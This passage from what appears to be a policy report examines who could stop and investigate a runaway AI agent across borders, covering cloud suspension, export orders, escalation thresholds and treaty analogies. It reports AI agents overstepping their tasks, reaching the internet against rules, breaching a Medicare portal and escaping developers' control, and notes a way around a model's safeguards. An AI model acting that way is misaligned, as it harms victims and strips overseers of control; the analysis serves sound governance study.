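Both systems protect banks from failures by their own suppliers. If an agent overloaded a cloud that many banks used, supervisors would have good reason to step in. But they have no general power to make the provider remove another customer's software for attacking someone elsewhere. Ordering banks to stop using that cloud would hurt the banks without stopping the agent.

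Neither system helps in the test case. The bank is Australian, and it isn't necessarily a customer of either cloud provider.

### How export controls switched off two Anthropic models

The strongest recent example of a government order stopping an AI service comes from export law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

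CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the government did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Without them, a company ordered to restrict access by nationality has little choice but to block everyone.

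The warning came from Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found what the government called a way around Fable's safeguards, which could give users the more dangerous abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. Amazon thus had a part in stopping a model, but by going to the government rather than by suspending a customer.

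On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (Geo News, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

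The US government took a softer approach to OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman's complaint that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

These episodes show how quickly the US government can restrict a service, but export controls are poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent. The June order restricted who could use two models, so a similar order might not have stopped an agent that American staff were running internally. In November the government also abolished its export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Commerce had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing that category, so the June order presumably relied on broader powers.

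### Courts, emergency powers and the EU

A US court can act against more kinds of misbehaviour. A victim can sue the developer and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or two, and in urgent cases without first hearing the other side. The Federal Trade Commission can also ask a court for a temporary order if it has reason to believe a company is breaking consumer protection law. But whoever asks for the order has to know whom to sue and persuade a judge that the law is probably on their side, which may be difficult when nobody instructed the agent.

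Judges have issued such orders against malicious software. In October 2020 a federal court let Microsoft disable servers behind Trickbot, a network of infected computers controlled by criminals. Microsoft and its partners took down 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. The criminals then tried to add 59 more, and the companies disabled nearly all of those too.

Presidential emergency powers are of limited use for stopping an AI system. The economic emergency law behind the 2024 cloud proposal deals with threats that come largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American developer's own agent. A much older communications law lets the president close communication facilities during a war or under threat of war, but using it against one misbehaving agent would be drastic and legally doubtful.

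The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, though it may first hold formal discussions with the company. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to order these measures applies to what a developer offers on the EU market, and does not clearly cover an agent the developer uses only internally. The AI Act puts no duty on a cloud company that only rents out the servers. No US agency has a comparable power written for AI models.

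### Stopping the agent in Ireland and Singapore

The developer could act fastest in the test case. Its accounts work in both countries, so it can end the agent's tasks and cancel the agent's passwords on both clouds from California. A US court order against the developer would reach both servers through those accounts, while an order from Dublin or Singapore would normally reach only servers in its own country.

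| Action | Who must act | Irish servers | Singaporean servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court order against the developer | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Irish court order or police seizure | Irish provider | Yes | No |
| Order under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Singaporean provider | No | Yes, if the incident is serious enough |
| US export order like the one in June | Developer | Perhaps not, if only Americans run the agent | Same |
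| EU restriction on the model | Developer | Not necessarily | No |
| German or Australian order to disconnect a victim | Supplier or bank | No | No |

In a serious cyber incident, Singapore's officials can order a company to take remedial action or stop an activity on an affected computer. The minister can order emergency measures against a grave and imminent threat to the country's essential services, security or foreign relations, among other things. But all the damage is in Germany and Australia, so Singapore would have to argue that an attack launched from its territory threatened its own interests.

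Germany has a similar problem within the EU. Since August 2026 its prosecutors have been able to order the Irish provider directly to preserve or produce evidence in a criminal case, but they cannot directly order it to shut down the servers and would need Ireland's help.

The cloud providers could act before any of these governments. By hour 3 the bank might trace hostile traffic to an address in Singapore and complain to the provider that owns it. That provider could suspend the servers under its contract that morning, without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. The supplier could likewise complain to the Irish provider. But neither provider has to act, and each would receive only the complaint about its own servers.

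Suppose only the Irish provider suspends its servers. Some of the attack may stop, and the German supplier may think it is over. But the agent is still running in Singapore, and it may be able to rent new servers if it can still use the developer's payment account. The Irish provider has no right to instruct its Singaporean competitor and may not know that the second set of servers exists. Microsoft's experience with Trickbot suggests that blocking known servers is not enough if whoever controls the attack can obtain more.

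Once the developer recognises its agent at hour 48, it can ask both providers to freeze the servers. This removes most of the providers' legal risk, because their customer has requested the suspension. The best order would be to cancel the agent's credentials and payment accounts first, then freeze both sets of servers at the same time and preserve their contents. If the agent had taken over the developer's cloud account, the providers would need another way to confirm that the request came from the developer. OpenAI's responders faced a similar situation in July, when they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service.

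If the agent were cancelling orders through a valid account, the cloud providers might see nothing wrong. The German supplier would then be in the best position to stop the damage, because it could close the account itself.

### When anyone can download the model

The developer can help in the test case because it controls the model and runs the agent. It could help much less if someone else had built the agent on a model with openly released weights. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so the developer has no central service to switch off or customer account to close. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot technically enforce it on copies it does not control.

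Government orders against the developer would also be mostly ineffective. The European Commission could demand that the developer withdraw the model, but existing copies would keep working. US export rules generally do not cover software already published for anyone to download. A court could order the person running the agent to stop, but that person might be unknown or live in a country that would not enforce the order.

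The two cloud providers would then matter much more, because they could still freeze the servers in Ireland and Singapore, no matter who had made the model. But an agent running on computers it had broken into, as the University of Toronto's experimental worm did, might have no cloud provider. The owner of each infected machine would have to find and clean it, while potential victims tried to keep the agent out.

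## Who would coordinate between governments?

No single government in the test case can reach all of the developer, both sets of servers and both victims, so officials in Washington, Dublin, Singapore, Berlin and Canberra would have to work together. They have several channels for this, most of them created for other purposes.

| Channel | Who belongs | What it can do | Has it handled a real AI incident? |
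|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Bodies from nine countries and the EU | Compare test methods, run joint tests | No public sign |
| FIRST, the main global forum for cyber response teams | More than 800 public and private teams | Put teams in touch, share technical details | None publicly known |
| Interpol | Police of 196 countries | Pass on alerts and requests | No public sign in a case like those of 2026 |
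| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | About 80 countries | Oblige members to help with criminal evidence | Same |
| OECD reporting framework | Open to any government or company | Provide a common format for reports | The OECD logs incidents from the news but does not respond to them |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | More than 100 states | List whom to call in each government | None publicly known |
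| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | 40 experts; all UN members | Assess research, discuss policy | No, neither has that job |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Warn each other of serious incidents | No known alert |

### Institutes, cyber teams and police

The AI safety institutes set up their network in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members mostly compare ways of testing models. Australia, Singapore and the United States belong directly, and Germany and Ireland belong through the EU, so officials from all five countries in the test case could find someone to contact. But the network has no power over its members, and a member can share only what it knows. Australia's institute would at first have known nothing about the Medicare breach.

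Cyber agencies have more practice at emergencies. Response teams founded FIRST in 1990, after struggling to coordinate against early computer worms. In the test case, Germany's BSI could send technical traces of the attack to its Australian counterpart, and the two might find that the traces match. This is probably the fastest way to connect the two cases before the developer comes forward. However, the BSI would need a reason to think anyone in Australia was affected, and both agencies would be looking for a hacker. Politics can also limit cooperation, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

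Interpol can pass a request from one police force to another but cannot order either to act. The Budapest Convention of 2001 is stronger because each party must keep a contact point open day and night, and can be asked to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. German police could use this to have the developer's logs preserved. But the treaty is for criminal cases and defines illegal access as intentional, so an agent that acts without instructions causes the same difficulty here as under national hacking laws.

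A newer UN convention against cybercrime has similar contact points and also requires intent. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have them yet.

### The OECD and the United Nations

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published its common reporting framework in February 2025. It lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. If Germany and Australia both used it, officials could compare their reports more easily. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, and the OECD has no emergency staff to read the reports.

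The UN's directory of cyber contacts, which opened in 2024, is more useful in the first hours of an incident than the UN's two newer AI bodies. The directory lists diplomatic and technical contacts for each participating government, and the UN tests whether they answer. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, one of the AI bodies, the scientific panel, summarises research, while the other, the Global Dialogue, is a forum for governments, companies and others.

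Just Security also argues that states may already have a legal duty to take care that agents built or used on their territory don't harm people abroad. On that view, Germany could complain that the United States had supervised the developer too loosely. But the agent's actions are not automatically attributed to the US government, unpredictable behaviour makes carelessness harder to prove, and no central body enforces the duty. Germany might have a reasonable legal case, but pursuing it could take until years after the supplier had recovered.

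### The US–China incident channel

The newest channel is between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first session that month.

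On 10 November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

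Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. On 20 November Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent added that the leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That promise is important, but it doesn't address the danger of a civilian agent straying from its task.

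UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published on Wallstreetcn by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had said the negotiators needed to settle which events to report, how soon to report them, what information to share, and what to do if one side stays silent. It also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, had suggested California could start cooperating before Washington was ready.

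Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one side calls the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would likely trigger a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

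Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report. The United States has no such system at the federal level, so Washington might have nothing to tell Beijing until a developer volunteers information. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

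None of this covers the test case, because China is not involved. China and Australia agreed in November to hold their own dialogue on AI safety and governance, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*, but they have not announced an incident channel.

### When should an incident go international?

Channels like these need a rule for when to use them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one. It draws on the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the rules of older fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance. It focuses on four kinds of danger: large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

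Their method is a sequence of eight questions about an incident that leads to one of three results. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response. "Alert" means others should get a warning, information or help. Otherwise, the incident needs no international action.

| Question | Threshold | Result if met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | AI was part of the chain of causes; if unsure, keep the case open | Continue |
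| 2. Is it in scope? | No sector is excluded | Continue |
| 3. Is it too dangerous to wait? | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; or a developer without a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down | Escalate |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Same root cause as another incident in roughly the past 30, 60 or 90 days | Assess the incidents together |
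| 5. How bad is the harm? | Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category | Escalate |
| 6. Is it crossing borders? | Confirmed harm in two countries; or spreading harm that needs action abroad or is irreversible | Escalate; alert if it is spreading across borders without meeting either condition |
| 7. Is the damage permanent? | Irreversible harm in one country has consequences in others | Escalate |
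| 8. Was it a near miss? | It could have reached level 4, and the same fault could affect other developers or countries | Alert |

The third question matters because a developer that loses control of a model may never see the harm that follows. If the developer has to wait for proof of deaths or damage before reporting the loss of control, other countries may find out too late to prevent harm.

The fourth has three time limits because some patterns take longer to notice. Incidents that share a technical fault, such as a faulty model, count together if they happen within about 30 days. The limit is 60 days for incidents involving products used in a similar way, and 90 days for those involving similar behaviour in different companies' models. Only a central body with reports from many developers could do most of this matching, and no such body exists.

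To judge whether damage is permanent, Gomez and colleagues ask four things in turn. Can someone halt the process? Can the operator regain control? Can engineers restore the system? Can society recover? For each, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (entirely permanent). An agent can score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, if it has stopped doing damage but nobody can control it again. Total damage is then:

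*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

*C* is the cost for each victim, *N* the number of victims and *C*ᵣ the cost of getting back to a workable state. If an agent corrupts records at 200 hospitals, at a cost of €10,000 each, and a quarter of the damage is permanent, the part in brackets is €500,000. Officials will rarely know these numbers on the first day, so they base the decision to escalate on the worst value of *D* that fits the evidence. This follows an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open until better information arrives is valuable when damage may be permanent and its extent is unclear.

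### How well did the thresholds work?

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten documented incidents, then varied the facts to see when the answers changed. Five cases were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three as needing no action.

The method worked best on events with a clear beginning and an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. The near-miss question was also useful. In January 2026, security researchers got into the database of a platform for AI agents in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. They disclosed the problem responsibly and the exposure ended within hours, so the harm was low, but the method still produced an alert.

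It did worse on harm that builds up slowly. According to OpenAI's figures, roughly half a million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mental health risks. Neither that case nor the large number of sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok reached "severe" in any single category. Both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders, although another passage in the paper says the Grok case escalated because of the severity question. The paper concludes that its severity scale is essentially useless for manipulation and psychological harm.

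The paper is also inconsistent about military AI. Its second question excludes no sector, but the test discarded the Israeli military's targeting systems as out of scope. They would have been the most severe of the ten cases.

The people who designed the method chose and scored the ten cases used to test it. This modest test doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm, or whether officials in two countries would give the same answers. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado accept that the rules depend on agreed definitions and on who can see which data. They also don't address which institution should apply the questions, which is what the governments in the test case most need to know.

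### The test case and Medicare under these thresholds

At hour 0, nobody could make much progress. The BSI knows only that a supplier's systems are failing. If it is confident that a human hacker is responsible and no AI was involved, it would drop the case at the first question. If it is unsure, it keeps the case open while it looks for evidence.

At hour 48 the developer recognises its agent, and the third question applies. The developer may be able to shut the agent down, but that ability isn't *confirmed* until it has checked both clouds. On a strict reading, the developer should therefore escalate at once.

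Suppose instead that it stops every copy within a minute and can prove it. The damage runs to millions and nobody is hurt, so the harm may be below level 4. But the agent has harmed victims in both Germany and Australia, which is enough to escalate the case under the sixth question. If the agent were only cancelling orders at the German supplier and was still doing so, the case would also escalate, because stopping the agent requires action outside Germany. The method has an advantage over most cyber rules because it doesn't depend on a break-in.

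The sixth question is also too easy to satisfy. It sets no minimum amount of harm, so a shopping agent that wasted €50 in each of two countries would qualify. The paper notes a related problem: a model used worldwide and causing continuous harm would trigger escalation forever. It suggests agreeing on a normal level for such harm and escalating when it rises sharply.

The Medicare breach, by contrast, would not lead to an alert under the paper's eight questions, because it affected only one country and did little harm. Australia lacked legal reach over the foreign developer, which the paper lists as a reason for an alert. But as the questions are written, the answer to the sixth, on whether the affected country can cope, doesn't affect the result.

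The breach might still have counted as part of a pattern if it had the same technical cause as the attack on Hugging Face, since it happened about three weeks earlier, within the 30-day limit. But only OpenAI could have connected the two, and it could not have done so before August.

### Aviation: who investigates a crash

Other industries have had to decide the same things, and three treaty systems assign some of the roles before anything goes wrong.

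Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, deals with investigations. The country where an accident occurs, the "state of occurrence", must open one and promptly notify the others involved. It can hand all or part of the work to another country by agreement. Four other states have a right to send a representative:

- the state of registry, where the aircraft is registered
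- the state of the operator, usually the airline's home country
- the state of design, which oversees the company that designed the aircraft
- the state of manufacture, which oversees the company that assembled it

These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights. Any state must give the investigators relevant information it has if they ask for it. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent another accident, and any attempt to assign blame is separate.

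If nobody can establish that an aircraft accident happened in a particular country, the country where the aircraft is registered leads the investigation. Malaysia therefore led the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in March 2014 and is thought to have crashed in the Indian Ocean. Seven other countries sent representatives, including the United States, because Boeing had built the aircraft, and Britain, because Rolls-Royce had made the engines. The investigators could not determine the cause, and relatives criticised how Malaysia handled the early search. But the governments did not have to negotiate over who should lead the investigation while the aircraft was still missing.

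### Nuclear accidents: who gives warning and who asks for help

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Moscow admitted it two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. By September governments had agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The first covers early notification. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety, the state responsible for the facility must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep the information up to date. Every party names a contact point available at all hours.

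The second covers assistance. A country in trouble can ask any other party or the IAEA for help. A country that is asked must quickly say what it can provide, but it does not have to provide anything. The country receiving help normally directs the work inside its own territory, so foreign experts do not bring a competing chain of command.

The warning duty has an obvious weakness because it relies on governments to report their own accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. In 2019 Olivier Masson and dozens of other scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most likely to Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. It could also have argued that it had no duty to report,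 because the amounts over Europe were harmless.

The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect the site. European scientists could still use a network of instruments and wind data to trace the source, but no comparable network tracks AI agents.

### Disease: who raises the alarm

The International Health Regulations apply to 196 countries. Each must have a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach day or night. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it meets any two of four conditions:

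- The public health impact is serious.
- The event is unusual or unexpected.
- It could well spread to other countries.
- It could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

Governments must report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Gomez and colleagues modelled their third question on this requirement. They also note that a government need not confirm the cause of an outbreak before reporting it. An equivalent AI rule would let the BSI warn others about unexplained failures at hour 12, without knowing that an agent had caused them.

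The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. If the danger is serious enough, its director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting an expert committee. The declaration comes with non-binding recommendations for governments.

COVID-19 tested the WHO's system for coordinating governments in a health emergency. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so at least a week earlier, and that too many governments then spent February waiting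 to see what would happen.

The right to ask questions helped, but the declaration was late and many countries paid it little attention. Governments can also leave such arrangements. The United States, home to most of the developers discussed here, withdrew from the WHO in January 2026.

### Applying aviation's roles to an AI incident

Annex 13 divides the work most precisely of the three, so it is worth trying its roles on the test case.

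| Role in aviation | Closest match | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Germany and Australia, or Ireland and Singapore | Up to four countries qualify |
| State of registry | None | No country registers AI agents as it registers aircraft |
| State of the operator | United States | The developer ran the agent |
| State of design | United States | The same company designed it |
| State of manufacture | United States | The same company trained the model |

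The roles would fit some incidents well. The Medicare breach did damage only in Australia, so Australia would have led the investigation and the United States would have had a right to take part. Australia could also have required the US government to share any relevant information it held, which would have been better than arranging a call with OpenAI. But the US government may have held very little. The aviation system works because accident investigators in most countries can compel airlines and manufacturers to produce their records. The US would need a body with similar power over AI developers before it had much to share.

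The test case is much harder because it is unclear where the incident occurred. If it counts as occurring where the damage happened, Germany and Australia would each lead an investigation of the same agent, and a larger incident could produce fifty investigations. The countries leading them would have the most reason to want answers but would be furthest from the evidence.

If the incident is considered to have occurred where the servers are, Ireland and Singapore would lead the investigation. They can secure the machines, as the country where a plane crashes secures the wreckage. But a developer may choose a data centre because it is cheap or has spare capacity, so Singapore might have to run a major investigation only because servers cost less to rent there. An agent can also be copied to a third country during the incident.

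Aviation would normally turn to the state of registry, but AI has none. The nearest substitute is the state of the operator. In the test case, that is only the United States, where investigators could reach the logs and the engineers. But the US government would then be judging one of its own leading companies, and possibly its own failure to supervise that company. Germany and Australia would want at least the rights that Annex 13 gives to accredited representatives.

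Aviation hasn't eliminated that conflict of interest either. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, which put Iran in charge of investigating its own forces. Iran did not send the flight recorders to France to be read until July. A similar problem would arise with AI if a government's own institute was running the agent, as Britain's was when it tested Claude Mythos 5.

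Annex 13 can concentrate on finding the cause of an aircraft accident because the accident is usually over when investigators arrive. In the test case, the agent is still running when the first reports come in. For the first two days, governments would need something closer to the nuclear conventions, with a duty to warn and a clear rule on who directs the help. After that, they would need something like Annex 13.

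If the agent used a model that anyone can download, the roles would fall to different countries. The state of design might be France or China, while the operator might be an unknown person in another country. Without a developer's logs, investigators would have to rely on evidence from the servers and the victims' systems. The countries where that evidence is would then lead the investigation, provided they could agree on which of them should do so.

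## What has been proposed to settle responsibility in advance?

Researchers, legislators and one AI developer have proposed ways to decide in advance who responds to an AI incident. Some proposals would name a lead agency, while others would create duties to report or powers to stop a model. Several predate July 2026, so the year's incidents are a fair test of them.

### A lead agency chosen before the emergency

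Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined three hypothetical emergencies: a model that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a publicly available model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, they considered whether the US government would detect the danger, whether the right officials would hear of it, and whether those officials could respond.

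They thought a warning could easily get stuck inside the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why a model that speeds up AI research is an emergency. Something similar happened in Australia, where OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

Their main remedy is an AI emergency preparedness office. It would stay in regular contact with developers, forecast dangerous abilities, write response plans, coordinate other agencies, and alert the president. The plans would include contact details for AI companies and compute providers. The office would get information from a hotline with trained staff, auditors working inside AI companies, and regular interviews with the companies' employees.

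The paper calls for clearer delegation among agencies but suggests that the new office could work out the details. It also proposes that the government halt a dangerous model's development within 48 hours of detecting a runaway acceleration in AI research, but an office that only coordinates could not order the halt.

The proposal is modeled on the White House pandemic office, which Congress created after COVID-19. That office is also a warning, because news reports in 2025 described it as almost empty after the change of president. The United States has no comparable office for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to accept outside evaluators inside their companies.

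In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, criteria for detecting such incidents, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance. They warned that containment might fail if a system had already gained control of significant resources.

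The US definition of a control incident, published in October 2026, provides part of what the RAND recommendations call for. But it helps companies decide what to report voluntarily and does not trigger any government action. The recommendations address governments in general, so a government that followed them would still have to choose a lead agency.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes making CAISSI, then called CAISI, the lead federal agency on AI risks and giving it enough money for the job. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security. CISA would update its response manuals with help from AI companies, and government and industry would hold regular joint exercises.

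CAISSI would know what to ask a developer, but making it the lead agency would not oblige developers to answer. CNAS partly anticipates this by recommending a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. But in an emergency, both CAISSI and the White House working group could reasonably claim to be coordinating the response.

The administration has since departed from the CNAS idea by creating the Super Intelligence Force and planning to move senior CAISSI staff to the White House. Some members of Congress have come closer to it. A House discussion draft from June would give CAISSI a central role in incident reporting and federal coordination, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The draft would also give it $100 million a year, ten times its current funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

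### Duties that begin before a model's release

A lead agency can only coordinate a response to something it knows about. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a set of legal duties that start before a model's release and continue until developers have fixed whatever went wrong:

1. Before releasing a highly capable model, the developer writes a "national security case". This sets out claims about why the model is safe enough to release, with test results to support them.
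2. Any event that weakens one of those claims counts as an incident.
3. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. If the danger continues, the agency contains it or coordinates the companies and other agencies that can.
5. Afterwards, the agency can examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their precautions.

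Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure, and then discovers the model giving such a user step-by-step help with an attack on an electricity substation. The developer must report this even if no power outage follows, because its claim was wrong.

Ortega borrowed the approach from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. In 2024 an American nuclear operator reported that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in during a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours. The operator had to report this even though there was no sign of a meltdown. California's AI law, by contrast, requires reports mostly after deaths, injuries or a catastrophe.

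This definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

A bigger weakness is that the proposal covers only models released to the public. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal. Ortega notes that developers could also write safety cases for models they use internally. If the proposal required this, OpenAI might have had to tell the government in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that an agent had broken the rules by reaching the internet.

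Ortega does not say which agency should have the job, and leaves open how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download. No country has adopted the full regime.

### Who could stop a model under the bills in Congress?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models because no law written for AI gave it a clearer way to act. LawAI described this as a de facto licensing system and concluded that the United States urgently needed a federal law. Members of Congress have since proposed several but disagree about who should be able to stop a model.

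The House's FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and continually assess safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

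The order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. That is an advantage over the EU's powers, which do not clearly cover an agent that a developer uses only internally.

The original bill would have overridden state laws on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November.

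Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act. Developers would have to maintain a technical way to shut down their systems, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The technical requirement is useful because an order achieves little if the company has no working off switch. But if Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, two departments could have power over the same model, and Congress would need to say which should act first.

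MeriTalk reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

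The NSA would have 30 days for the review and could get 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This stops officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through unexamined. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill goes well beyond Trump's executive order of 2 June, which sets up voluntary reviews and rules out compulsory licensing.

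A review before release would not have prevented most of the incidents of 2026. A model can pass a test for dangerous abilities and still go beyond its task later, and a developer can run an agent internally before submitting it for review.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report a loss of control over autonomous agents, even if it has not caused a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

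None of these bills has become law. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a bill under discussion in the Senate as the most likely vehicle for action in 2026 but reported disputes over how far it should go. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto from Trump, who opposes strict regulation.

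### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed the draft. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and undergo periodic reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

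Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would report major safety incidents to Commerce too. The bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework covered only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that it also included fines based on a company's worldwide revenue.

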